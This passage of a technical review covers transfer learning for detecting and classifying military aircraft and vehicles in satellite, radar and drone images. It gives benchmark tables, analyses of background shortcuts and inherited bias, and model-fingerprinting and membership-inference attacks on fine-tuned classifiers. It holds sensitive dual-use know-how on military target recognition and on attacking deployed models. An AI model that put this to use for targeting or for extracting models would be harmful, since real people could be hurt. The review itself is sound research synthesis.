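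Detection in ordinary camera images has gone less well. In the STORE tests, Liezenga and colleagues compared eight detector families before and after fine-tuning on VisDrone's civilian drone images. The 80 test videos, which include military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, have never been public, so the detectors can't have seen them in training.

The table shows AP at the 0.5 threshold for four of the larger detectors. The ground columns cover footage from ground level.

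| Detector | Air, as released | Air, after VisDrone | Ground, as released | Ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| D-FINE M | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |

All four detectors improved on aerial images and got worse on ground-level ones, but the transformer-based RT-DETR and D-FINE gained more and lost less than the two YOLO detectors. The losses look like catastrophic forgetting, since most of the original training images were taken from the ground. The trade-off is worthwhile for an air force that only needs to detect aircraft from above, but no detector scored as high as 30 on aerial images.

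Liezenga and colleagues therefore conclude that training on military images is still crucial. One reason is that no detector reached 10 on the stricter mAP50:95 for objects under 32 × 32 pixels seen from the air. Another is that the test was easier than a real task. VisDrone has no military classes, so the team merged every tank, truck and car into one "vehicle" class. Even with a perfect score, a person would still have had to work out which vehicles were a threat.

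The study doesn't measure how much military training images would help, because the team used all their military footage for testing. They base their conclusion on the low scores of the alternatives, and it may be too pessimistic for aircraft. A fighter would usually count as a medium-sized object in satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels. On medium objects, with both viewpoints combined, the best released version in each family scored between about 23 and 34 on mAP50:95, which is modest but far better than the scores for small objects.

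The team plans to train on military images next and also recommends simulated ones. Some of the same Dutch researchers have already trained detectors on simulated images and a few real ones, with the help of large base models.

### How many labels a borrowed model saves

In *Self-Supervised Pretraining on Satellite Imagery*, Bourcier, Floquet and colleagues (2022) directly measured how many labels pretraining saves. Working with the French company Preligens, they trained a detector to find vehicles in satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels, using data meant to represent the surveillance of strategic sites. They trained it on 19, 108 or 204 large images, containing about 11,800, 58,200 and 115,600 labelled vehicles respectively, and tested it on images of different sites.

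The study compared backbones that started from random weights, from pretraining on ImageNet photographs, and from pretraining on unlabelled satellite images. The scores are F1 in per cent. Any overlap between a predicted box and a true one counted as a match, because the purpose was to count vehicles.

| Starting point | 19 images | 108 images | 204 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.0 | 55.1 | 74.7 |
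| ImageNet photographs | 61.4 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Unlabelled satellite images | 65.1 | 76.1 | 79.9 |

With 19 images, the ImageNet start was worth 35 points. With 204 images, it was worth about five. These differences can be turned into a number of labels. In a radar test with 50 vehicle types, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about the same amount each time they halved the training data. Suppose the F1 scores here behave in the same way between 108 and 204 images. A detector starting from random weights then gains 19.6 points when its labels double. To get from 55.1 to 61.4, it would need

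58,200 × 2^(6.3 / 19.6) ≈ 73,000 labelled vehicles.

The ImageNet start reached 61.4 with 11,800 labels, about a sixth as many as the random start needed, though that ratio is a rough interpolation. With 58,200 labels it reached 75.1, while the random start needed twice as many to reach 74.7. Transfer is therefore very attractive for a rare aircraft type, which has few labelled images, and much less important for a common one.

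The satellite start took no labels at all. Bourcier and colleagues used 363,571 images from a public collection that shows the same places on different dates. They trained the backbone to produce similar features for two images of one place and different features for images of different places. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two images of the same place, each s⁻ is the similarity to an image of another place, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the only other image has a similarity of 0.2, the loss is 0.05. If both similarities are 0.5, they don't distinguish the image of the same place from the other image, and the loss is 0.69. In practice, each comparison involved 65,536 other images. To keep the loss low, the backbone has to respond to lasting features of a place rather than to changes in light or season.

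Pretraining on unlabelled satellite images beat pretraining on ImageNet by 3.7 points with 19 labelled images, but the advantage almost disappeared with 204. An organisation with many unlabelled satellite images can therefore benefit from them, mainly when it has few labelled examples of an object.

Classifying the vehicles was much harder than detecting them. The next table shows AP for the three most common of the eight classes, with ImageNet pretraining.

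| Class | 19 images | 108 images | 204 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 54.2 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Military | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.8 |
| Armoured | 0.8 | 5.7 | 21.4 |

The largest training set had over 29,000 military vehicles, far above the number in Dstl's rule of thumb, but the AP for that class was only 32.8. At this resolution, a military truck may look much like a civilian one. Aircraft are larger and their outlines differ more, so their types should be easier to tell apart. But a fine-tuned model that finds nearly every aircraft may still misidentify their types.

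The best start also differed between common and rare classes. The satellite start did better overall on the three classes in the table, which made up about 96.5% of the vehicles. ImageNet did better on missile launchers, electronics vehicles and heavy equipment, which together made up about 2%. Bourcier and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite collection was itself dominated by a few kinds of place, whereas ImageNet's classes are balanced, and that the satellite collection's imbalance carried over. If they are right, this matters for military aircraft, because the rarest types are often the ones an analyst most wants to find.

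The US Air Force study of missile launchers had even less data, with 60 launcher images for training. Verenich and colleagues fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, and all six beat the same networks trained from random weights, both on the laboratory's own images and on a separate set collected from open sources. This suggests that the fine-tuned networks had not simply memorised one collection.

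Researchers disagree about why transfer works when data are scarce. Raghu and colleagues found that, with medical images, most of the benefit came from the size of the borrowed networks and little from their features. Verenich and colleagues argue that features matter more when both tasks use ordinary photographs. Their best evidence is that retraining only the last layer worked. Every other layer was frozen, so the benefit had to come from the borrowed features. VGG11 has about a hundred times as many parameters as SqueezeNet but was not significantly better on the open-source images. Larger models did better in the STORE tests, though, perhaps because finding small objects in a cluttered scene is harder than deciding whether a photograph contains a launcher.

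### Photographs, satellite images or radar

Developers can start from a vehicle model, a general model trained on web photographs, or a model trained on satellite or radar images. The best choice depends on the sensor and on how many labels they have.

For ordinary satellite images, a general model can be enough. *DINOv3* (2025) describes large models trained on either web or satellite images. With frozen backbones, the two versions between them set new records on 12 of 15 tasks with overhead images. The web-trained version had the best result on DIOR, a standard test of object detection in overhead images. DIOR covers many kinds of object, so this is only indirect evidence about aircraft.

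Radar images are too different from photographs for borrowed training to work without adaptation. Inkawhich compared base models on ten radar tasks, all with ground vehicles. With frozen backbones and the nearest-neighbour method, a web-trained DINOv3 averaged 30.8% accuracy and a satellite-trained one of the same size averaged 25.6%, even though satellite images seem closer to radar images than web photographs do. Inkawhich's explanation is that satellite images mostly train a model to recognise scenes, while web photographs train it to recognise objects, which is what these tasks required. A developer choosing a base model for aircraft should probably consider what the model learned to distinguish as well as what its training images looked like.

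Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between base models, as the next table shows. The scores are average accuracy over the same ten tasks. SARATR-X is a public radar model introduced in *SARatrX* (2024).

| Base model | Frozen, nearest neighbour | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, web photographs | 29.5 | 71.7 | 70.5 |
| SARATR-X, radar images | 43.2 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| DINOv2 plus 110,000 radar images | 61.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
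| DINOv2 plus radar images and ATRNet-STAR | 79.6 | 84.0 | 79.1 |

Training on the 110,000 radar images improved DINOv2's results by 32 points without fine-tuning, but by less than two with LoRA. The benefit also shrank as the number of labels grew. On a task with 40 vehicle types, with both versions using LoRA, the radar-trained version led the web-trained one by 7.3 points with ten labelled images per type and by 5.8 points with fifty. With a hundred or more, the web-trained version was slightly ahead. Bourcier and colleagues found a similar pattern with satellite images, where starting from a specialised model helped with 19 images but hardly at all with 204.

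The last row needs more caution because seven of the ten tasks come from ATRNet-STAR. Its standard training set is a random 70% of 97,375 images, and several of the harder tasks split the same images differently. The model had therefore probably seen many of those tasks' test images, though without labels. The three tests on military vehicles don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of what the civilian images add.

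When labels are plentiful, the choice of network can matter as much as the images it was first trained on. With the full ATRNet-STAR training set, Liu and colleagues got 96.4% from SARATR-X and 86.8% from HiViT, the same kind of network without the radar training. But ConvNeXt, a different network first trained on photographs, reached 96.0%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), the gap between SARATR-X and ConvNeXt was also small, at half a point. Both networks relied partly on the background, which is one reason such models often fail in new scenes.

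Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also started from DINOv2 in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, and trained a radar base model on more than 360,000 public radar images. They added artificial speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar, to one copy of each image and trained the model to give both copies similar features at each location. They report the best results so far on most of their classification and detection measures.

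For clear satellite images, developers now have a more direct option than training first on vehicles or photographs. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined and relabelled many public datasets, including the military aircraft set MAR20, into one with 174,488 images and about 2.56 million boxes. It includes 102,076 aircraft labelled by type, across 45 types, or nearly 2,300 per type on average. The paper's detector averaged 80.6 on nine outside benchmarks covering aircraft, vehicles, ships and other objects, without training on any of them. The strongest competing method averaged 75.5, although it had trained on each benchmark's own images. Three of the nine benchmarks share a source with the new dataset, but their test images are not in it.

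The average doesn't show how well the detector classifies military aircraft, and rare types may still have few examples. But a developer with clear satellite images would now probably do better starting from this detector than from a vehicle model. Vehicle models remain more useful for radar, where public aircraft data are still scarce.

### Who can build such a detector

With transfer learning, whoever builds the dataset or base model takes on most of the expense and labour. ATRNet-STAR cost about 1.45 million yuan, or roughly 200,000 US dollars. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked on them for about four more. Labelling LEVIRDet took over 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Both teams released their data publicly, and Yang and colleagues also released their trained models.

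Adapting a model takes much less computing than the original training. Verenich and colleagues did all their training on a computer with one RTX 2080, a graphics card sold for video games, and published their code. Inkawhich used LoRA to train about 1.35 million weights instead of 87 million. A small military, a company or an armed group with some programming skill could therefore build a basic aircraft detector without a large laboratory.

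Researchers in rival countries also use each other's datasets and models. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's best radar model used the ATRNet-STAR images, which came from China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The Nanjing group behind XuanJian-DINOSAR started from a model that an American company had released.

Small actors will find it much easier to count military aircraft than to identify their exact type. *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (2026) reports an mAP of 95 for a detector that sorts aircraft into civilian, military and private, which could be enough to count the military aircraft at an airfield. Identifying the exact type takes more labelled examples and people who can label them correctly, and the Preligens results suggest that borrowed training only partly makes up for a lack of these.

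A small actor also needs suitable images. Commercial satellite images are widely available, and Inkawhich notes that commercial radar images are becoming easier to get and that some are free. But images taken at night, through haze or from a particular drone may have to come from the actor's own sensors.

Testing may be the hardest part to do with few images. Suppose a detector finds all 20 aircraft in a test set. A detector that misses 14% of aircraft would still do that about one time in twenty, because 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the detector would have to find every aircraft in a test set of about 300. That is five times the number of launcher images that Verenich and colleagues used for training. A group with enough images to adapt a detector may therefore have too few to find out how often it fails.

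## Background shortcuts and blind spots that carry over

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but isn't part of the object, such as the concrete under every bomber. Test images from the same collection usually contain the same cue, so a model that relies on it can still score well, but its accuracy drops when the surroundings change. A fine-tuned aircraft detector can learn shortcuts from its own small training set or inherit them from the base model, because a few hundred aircraft images may not be enough to undo what the base model learned.

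### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya measured how much the ground reveals about the vehicle in radar images. Shaya fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a network trained on photographs, on three versions of each dataset: full images, images with a square containing the vehicle blacked out, and images with everything outside that square blacked out. The test images were masked in the same way as the training images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

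| Dataset | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 military vehicles | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 civilian vehicles | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR background test, the square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground visible. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so its size couldn't reveal the vehicle type. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are off-centre, a network given only the square's position scored 5.2%, so position explains little of the 63.3%. A small network trained from random weights still reached 61.8% on the MSTAR frames, so the shortcut doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

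Networks can identify a vehicle from the ground around it because the training and test images have so much in common. Most public MSTAR images come from one location, according to Liu and colleagues. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces part of the cue to the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which follows similar patterns in the training and test images. Randomising this ratio made networks depend less on the ground, but large networks still overfitted to the ground's texture. ATRNet-STAR has several scenes, but its standard split is random and can put similar views of the same parked vehicle in both the training and test sets. This probably accounts for part of the 63.3%.

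These scores show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not how much a network uses it when the vehicle is visible too. Shaya cites a more direct test by Belloni and colleagues, who removed the ground from the images given to an already trained MSTAR classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the vehicle masked. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar look of the masked images.

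### When the scene changes

Shaya's test on new scenes avoids this problem because each network again trained on images with the same masking as its test images. The networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and were then tested on vehicles in a factory, a city and woodland. In the table, "familiar scenes" are held-out images from the two training scenes.

| Input | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
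|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

Removing the background raised accuracy by eight points on the new scenes, with gains in all three. A network trained on full images must therefore have used the background, which led to extra mistakes in the new scenes. But even the vehicle-only network lost about 64 points, so the ground outside the square can't be the main cause of the drop. Buildings and trees hide parts of vehicles and add reflections. The square also includes a lot of ground, since it is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box, 45 pixels wide, fills less than a third of it. The shortcut may therefore reduce accuracy by more than eight points.

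Using a base model trained on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with one such model, SARATR-X, which matched ConvNeXt on full images of familiar scenes. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt. On new scenes it scored only 16.8% with full images and 26.1% with the vehicle alone. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned a great deal about ground texture during its original training, in which it filled in hidden parts of radar images, but hasn't tested this. The study covers one radar model and one way of fine-tuning it, and Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X did slightly better than ConvNeXt on new scenes. It is therefore less certain that radar pretraining strengthens the shortcut than that it fails to remove it.

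In their original ATRNet-STAR tests, Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of other changes. The next table shows accuracy for two classifiers and mAP50 for two detectors, one of which, DiffDet4SAR, was designed for radar.

| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt, classifier | SARATR-X, classifier | SARATR-X, detector | DiffDet4SAR, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 |
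| Scene | 16.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| Downward viewing angle | 43.1 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| Direction from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1 | 26.4 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 75.1 |

Smaller training sets can't explain most of the losses under changed conditions. The frequency test had about 27,700 training images, against 68,091 for the standard test, yet three of the four models still scored above 87. The scene and angle tests had about 18,600 to 24,400. The detectors had to identify which of the 40 types each vehicle was as well as locate it, so their low scores don't mean that they missed most vehicles. In woodland, the classifier ConvNeXt named only 4.2% of vehicles correctly, while the detector DiffDet4SAR had an mAP50 of 32.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors separate objects from clutter better than classifiers do, which is mildly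 encouraging for aircraft detection.

### Unfamiliar angles and missing types

A radar image changes with the angle at which the radar looks down. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four angles and tested them at the angles left out. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. At the training angles, average accuracy was between 71% and 89%.

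Training on more angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. At a 15° gap, networks trained at one, two or three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. For test images at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, while splitting the images between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because fewer of them came from 30°, the more useful angle. The result might be different with many more images at every angle, but for a small aircraft dataset, images close to the expected viewing angle are probably more useful than images from a wider range of angles.

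A more realistic reference collection covers most types at the required angle but lacks a few. Shaya simulated this by including 115 images at each of two angles for thirty types, and 230 images at only the first angle for the other ten, then testing at the second angle. Shaya repeated this with each group of ten as the missing types.

| Training angle of missing types → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Accuracy on the other thirty types | Missing-type images assigned to one of the thirty |
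|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

All figures are percentages. In the last row, adding images of the other types reduced accuracy on the missing types from 22.4% to 9.0%. Shaya attributes this to the networks using the angle itself as a shortcut. Only 30 types appeared at 60° in training, so looking like a 60° view became evidence that an image showed one of those 30. Random guessing among all 40 types would have assigned 75% of the images to those 30, but the networks assigned 89.5% to them.

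The same thing could happen if an air force's collection shows common transports from every angle but a rare bomber from only one. The fine-tuned model would do well on the transports, so its users might not notice that it was labelling the bomber as a transport. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests having software compare it with the angles in the reference collection for each candidate type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

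### Why fine-tuning can leave an old habit in place

The shortcuts so far came from the data used to train or fine-tune the model. Others come with the base model, and Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple linear model to explain why they can survive. Like a detector's head, the model computes a score as a weighted sum of features, and it converts this score into a probability p. For a training image with label y (0 or 1), the gradient for the weight on feature x is

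∂L/∂w = (p − y) × x

If a cue never appears in the fine-tuning images, its input x is always zero, so the gradient for its weight is also zero and the weight keeps its value from the base model. If that weight is 2 and the cue later appears with a strength of 1, it adds 2 to the score, which is enough to raise a probability of 50% to 88%.

With 2,048 features and only 300 images, training can change the weights in at most 300 independent directions, so at least 1,748 directions stay as they were. Ordinary weight decay would slowly shrink the weights in those directions. Li and colleagues' penalty against forgetting would hold them in place, so it could preserve shortcuts and blind spots along with useful features.

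An adapted detector has a new head, so the weight the old head gave to a background cue is gone. But the backbone's features may still respond to that cue, and the new head has not been trained on images that would teach it to ignore the cue.

Salman and colleagues tested this on real networks. In one experiment, the base model learned to tell dogs from cats using images in which dogs usually appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on images of 485 dogs and 485 cats, with no people. Even after every layer had been retrained, people in the test images still strongly affected the model's answers.

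In another experiment, Salman and colleagues tested a bias that nobody had introduced on purpose, the tendency of a standard ImageNet model to classify a yellow circle as a tennis ball. They fine-tuned such a model on 6,667 photographs of aircraft in 100 classes, then pasted yellow circles onto the test photographs. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards certain aircraft classes, while those of a model trained from random weights on the same photographs did not. The aircraft data contained no tennis balls, so nothing in them could have corrected the bias. This is direct evidence that an irrelevant bias can carry over into an aircraft classifier, though the experiment doesn't measure how often it would cause errors in ordinary use.

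The main counterargument comes from *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023), which fine-tuned every layer of its models on photographs of faces and found that inherited bias often fades. The study compared a base model trained to tell men from women with base models trained on less gendered tasks. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the model trained on gender showed more gender bias than the others for only four of eleven facial attributes. The difference between base models disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

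Changing the mix of images also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the training images showing people with bags under their eyes, and the model's false-alarm rates for women and men differed by 0.46. Raising women's share to 30% cut the difference to 0.27 without reducing overall performance. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 0.05 but reduced overall performance slightly.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers, though this seems to be only part of the explanation. Freezing did matter in a test with an artificial cue, where showing the cue equally often in every class removed the model's reliance on it only if all layers could change. But a base model that had learned to associate men with old faces kept some of that association after full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces, evenly split by age and sex. This is possibly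 because the model had already learned the same task, judging age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned a different one. In both studies, the contents of the fine-tuning images mattered. More aircraft images will help much less if none show the misleading cue without the object it used to predict.

The choice of base model and frozen layers may also affect which shortcuts carry over. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found that two models pretrained on very large datasets kept more of their original biases than a small ResNet-18, which mostly took on those of the new data. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), the earlier layers mostly encoded the misleading cue, while the later layers lost the real one. Freezing early layers could therefore preserve a vehicle model's shortcuts. But if the base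 model learned from clean data, frozen layers can protect against shortcuts in the aircraft images, because the new head has to use the good features they produce.

Pretraining can also make a model slightly less biased than training from scratch. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that ImageNet pretraining passes on some reliance on where objects sit in the image, but models trained from random weights relied on position slightly more.

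### When the aircraft images add their own shortcut

A model fine-tuned from a clean base can still learn shortcuts from the fine-tuning data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) finds that pretraining can help a model handle kinds of image missing from the fine-tuning set, but doesn't correct biases within that set. It suggests relying on pretraining to keep the fine-tuning set small, and putting the effort into removing that set's biases. For aircraft, this could mean a few hundred images chosen so that each type appears on several surfaces and at several airfields.

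Fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut while barely changing the test score. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examined models that screen eye images for disease. In a small dataset where disease and age were correlated, fine-tuning left performance almost unchanged but nearly doubled one measure of the model's reliance on age. This did not happen with a larger dataset, but the two datasets also differed in how closely age and disease were linked, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

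Chest X-rays provide a similar but weaker case. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found one component of an ImageNet model that focused on text in the corner of the image, such as a hospital label, in 123 of 200 X-rays. After they fine-tuned every layer, it still did so in 121 of the 123. However, switching off this component in fine-tuned classifiers changed few diagnoses, and the changes were no more common in images where it had focused on the text. They argue that other components carry the same information. Alternatively, the text may have had little effect on the diagnoses.

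### From Southern to Northern California

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained a network on about 22,000 small overhead images from Southern California to decide whether each one showed a plane. On the same task with about 10,000 images from Northern California, the network was right 93% of the time, five points short of their 98% target.

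To find out what had changed, they calculated simple statistics for each image, such as its average brightness and how much its colours varied. They then looked for combinations of a statistic and a label that occurred in the north but not in the south. All eight that they found involved images with planes, including unusually dark ones. The network had learned what planes looked like in the south, and some northern planes looked different.

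Adding 157 northern images with the missing combinations to the training set recovered much of the loss. It raised accuracy by four points to 97%, compared with 95% for the same number of random northern images. The comparison slightly favours the chosen images, because they were probably hard to classify and were no longer in the test set. But even if the original network had misclassified all 157, removing them would explain only about 1.5 points of the gain. Retraining the last convolutional layer on 80% of the northern images raised accuracy to 98%, but required labelling about 8,000 images.

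The case shows that an aircraft classifier can fail in a nearby region, but it doesn't prove that this classifier relied on the background. The images could be darker because the time of day, the ground or the aircraft differed.

### Do aircraft detectors rely on tarmac?

*SAD* (2022), which introduces a dataset of airports in radar images, notes that aircraft usually park at airports, so finding the airport makes finding the aircraft much easier. This doesn't help when an aircraft is parked on a road or a grass strip.

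Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, warn that a model may learn to recognise the parking place instead of the aircraft. They labelled aircraft in 60 radar images of five airports, and one of the four main types appeared at only one airport, so a network could do well on that type by recognising the airport. They found that how an image was taken, especially the viewing geometry, affected performance under new conditions more than the shape of the aircraft did. This agrees with Shaya's results on vehicles.

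*Glassboxing Deep Learning to Enhance Aircraft Detection from SAR Imagery* (2021) provides the most direct evidence, with heat maps showing where detectors respond in radar images of airports. In one example, the last stage of a ResNet-50 backbone responded mainly to the background. A YOLOv5s backbone responded more to the aircraft and gave fewer false alarms, with precision 2.38 points higher. But as the X-ray study illustrates, a strong response to the background doesn't prove that the background affects the detector's output. None of these studies measured accuracy with the aircraft blanked out, so reliance on tarmac is still an inference.

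A background shortcut is plausible, especially in a detector adapted from a vehicle model. Wang and Russakovsky found that inherited bias was strongest when the old cue also predicted the new label, when the real object was harder to learn than the cue, and when there were few fine-tuning images. All three conditions could hold here, because vehicles and aircraft both spend much of their time on paved ground, aircraft are hard to recognise in radar images, and rare types have few examples. A developer can check for the shortcut by repeating Shaya's test, which takes two extra training runs, one with the aircraft blanked out and one with everything else blanked out. Comparing the two resulting models on airfields outside the training set would show whether the background helps the detector or causes mistakes.

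## What a fine-tuned model reveals about its origin and training images

An outsider who can send images to a fine-tuned model and see its outputs can often identify the public base model it came from. They can sometimes tell whether a particular image was in the fine-tuning set, and they may be able to train a close copy of the model. Most of these attacks fail if outsiders can't see a military system's outputs, but they become possible again if an enemy captures equipment that carries the model.

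### Identifying the base model

In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the attacker sees only the label that a fine-tuned model gives to each image. They start by downloading a candidate base model and computing its features F(x) for an ordinary photograph x, say of a bus. They then take a plain grey image x′ and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

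‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

which is the distance between the two sets of features. The finished x′ may look like noise to a person, but the candidate's backbone computes nearly the same features for it as for the bus.

If the fine-tuned model uses that backbone, its head receives almost the same numbers for both images and will usually give them the same label. The pair counts as a match even if the label is wrong. For example, an aircraft model might label both images "bomber". With a different backbone, the two images produce different features, so their labels match less often. The attacker repeats this for every candidate and picks the one with the largest share of matching pairs. If that share is below a threshold (30% for models with five or more classes), the attacker concludes that the base model isn't on the list.

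Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 126 classifiers with frozen backbones, built from seven public ImageNet models for six tasks, such as recognising digits or faces. The table's total counts both images in every pair for all seven candidate models.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct with photographs as x (%) | Correct with random noise as x (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
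| 10 | 140 | 95.2 | 50.8 |
| 50 | 700 | 100 | 62.7 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100 | 65.1 |

The attack was less reliable when none of the candidate base models was correct. It wrongly identified a base model for 5 of 18 classifiers whose real base wasn't among the candidates, and for 5 of 36 trained from random weights.

False matches are most common when a model has few classes. Classifiers built on VGG16 matched on 66% to 86% of the pairs made for the similar VGG19 when they had two classes, dogs and cats, but on only 4% to 13% when they had 100. A model that distinguishes twenty aircraft types would therefore probably be easier to trace than one that only separates military from civil aircraft.

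A stricter version of the attack ignores matches on the most common label and requires at least seven matches on other labels. A model that assigned labels at random would produce seven such matches less than 1% of the time, since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.008. Every identification that passed this check on the 126 classifiers was correct, but only 32 passed with ten pairs per candidate.

Retraining more of the backbone tended to make identification less accurate. The evidence weakened most for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, which contain layers that rescale features using running averages. Fine-tuning updates those averages, so the features drift from the base model's. The decline wasn't steady, possibly because Chen and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times lower when they retrained four or five blocks of layers. Discarding late layers also helped hide the origin. The attack identified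 all 126 models when they lacked the base's last block, but only 83 when they lacked the last two.

An attacker may also identify the right family of models but not the exact version. In a test where the candidates included clean base models and slightly altered copies, the attack picked the right one for 34 of 54 classifiers. Developers might therefore gain some protection by taking a public model trained on photographs and training it on private vehicle images before aircraft images.

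All these tests used image classifiers. A detector may be harder to identify, because it might draw no box on a noise-like image, leaving the attacker no label to compare. Researchers are also trying to trace language models, and *Stemma* (2026) tests this on models that developers have fine-tuned, merged or compressed.

Once attackers know the base model, they can download most of the fine-tuned model's weights, or close approximations of them, and use these to design images that cause errors.

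### Testing whether an image was in the training set

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) showed that membership inference can identify training records even when the attacker sees only a model's outputs. The simplest test is to check for unusually high confidence. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the correct label on its training images, so it might assign 0.99 for a bomber photograph it trained on and 0.90 for a similar new one.

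This test often fails because some images are easy. A sharp photograph of a distinctive aircraft may get 0.99 even if the model has never trained on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by training many imitations of the target, called shadow models, half of them with the image in question and half without. It converts each model's probability p for the correct label into a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), and computes

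LR = (likelihood of the target's score if the image was in training) / (likelihood if it wasn't)

Suppose shadow models trained with the image give it an average score of 5, those trained without it give it an average of 3, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the image a score of 4.5, the likelihood ratio is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2), or about 2.7, which is weak evidence that the image was in the training set. An attacker who wants few false positives would need a much higher ratio.

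*Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning for Remote Sensing Images* (Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple confidence test with LiRA on classifiers of aerial scenes, allowing false alarms on only 0.1% of images outside the training set. On one dataset, the confidence test found none of the training images and LiRA found 8.7%. On another, the confidence test found 1.8% and LiRA found 7.1%. The first classifier was 97.1% accurate on new images, so a model can perform very well and still reveal which images it was trained on.

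In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker can tell which images were used to train a model built by transfer learning. They trained a base model on photographs of everyday objects and fine-tuned it on three other sets, including flowers and faces. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the chance that a random training image gets a higher membership score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the fine-tuning images, AUC was between 0.954 and 0.998. For the base model's training images, it was 0.906 when they attacked the base model itself, but between 0.495 and 0.528 when they attacked the fine-tuned models.

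Zou and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model doesn't leak its base model's training images. That is probably too strong, because they tried one method with a single shadow model, and *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) reports the opposite. Whether the images leak matters less if they are already public.

They also found that freezing more layers reduced the leak. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such benefit against the strongest attacks, including LiRA. Training only the head leaked about as much as training adapters or every layer. This comparison is more convincing because it covers eight attacks, although its test of which layers to train used one network and one dataset of small photographs. A developer probably shouldn't count on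 frozen layers to protect training images.

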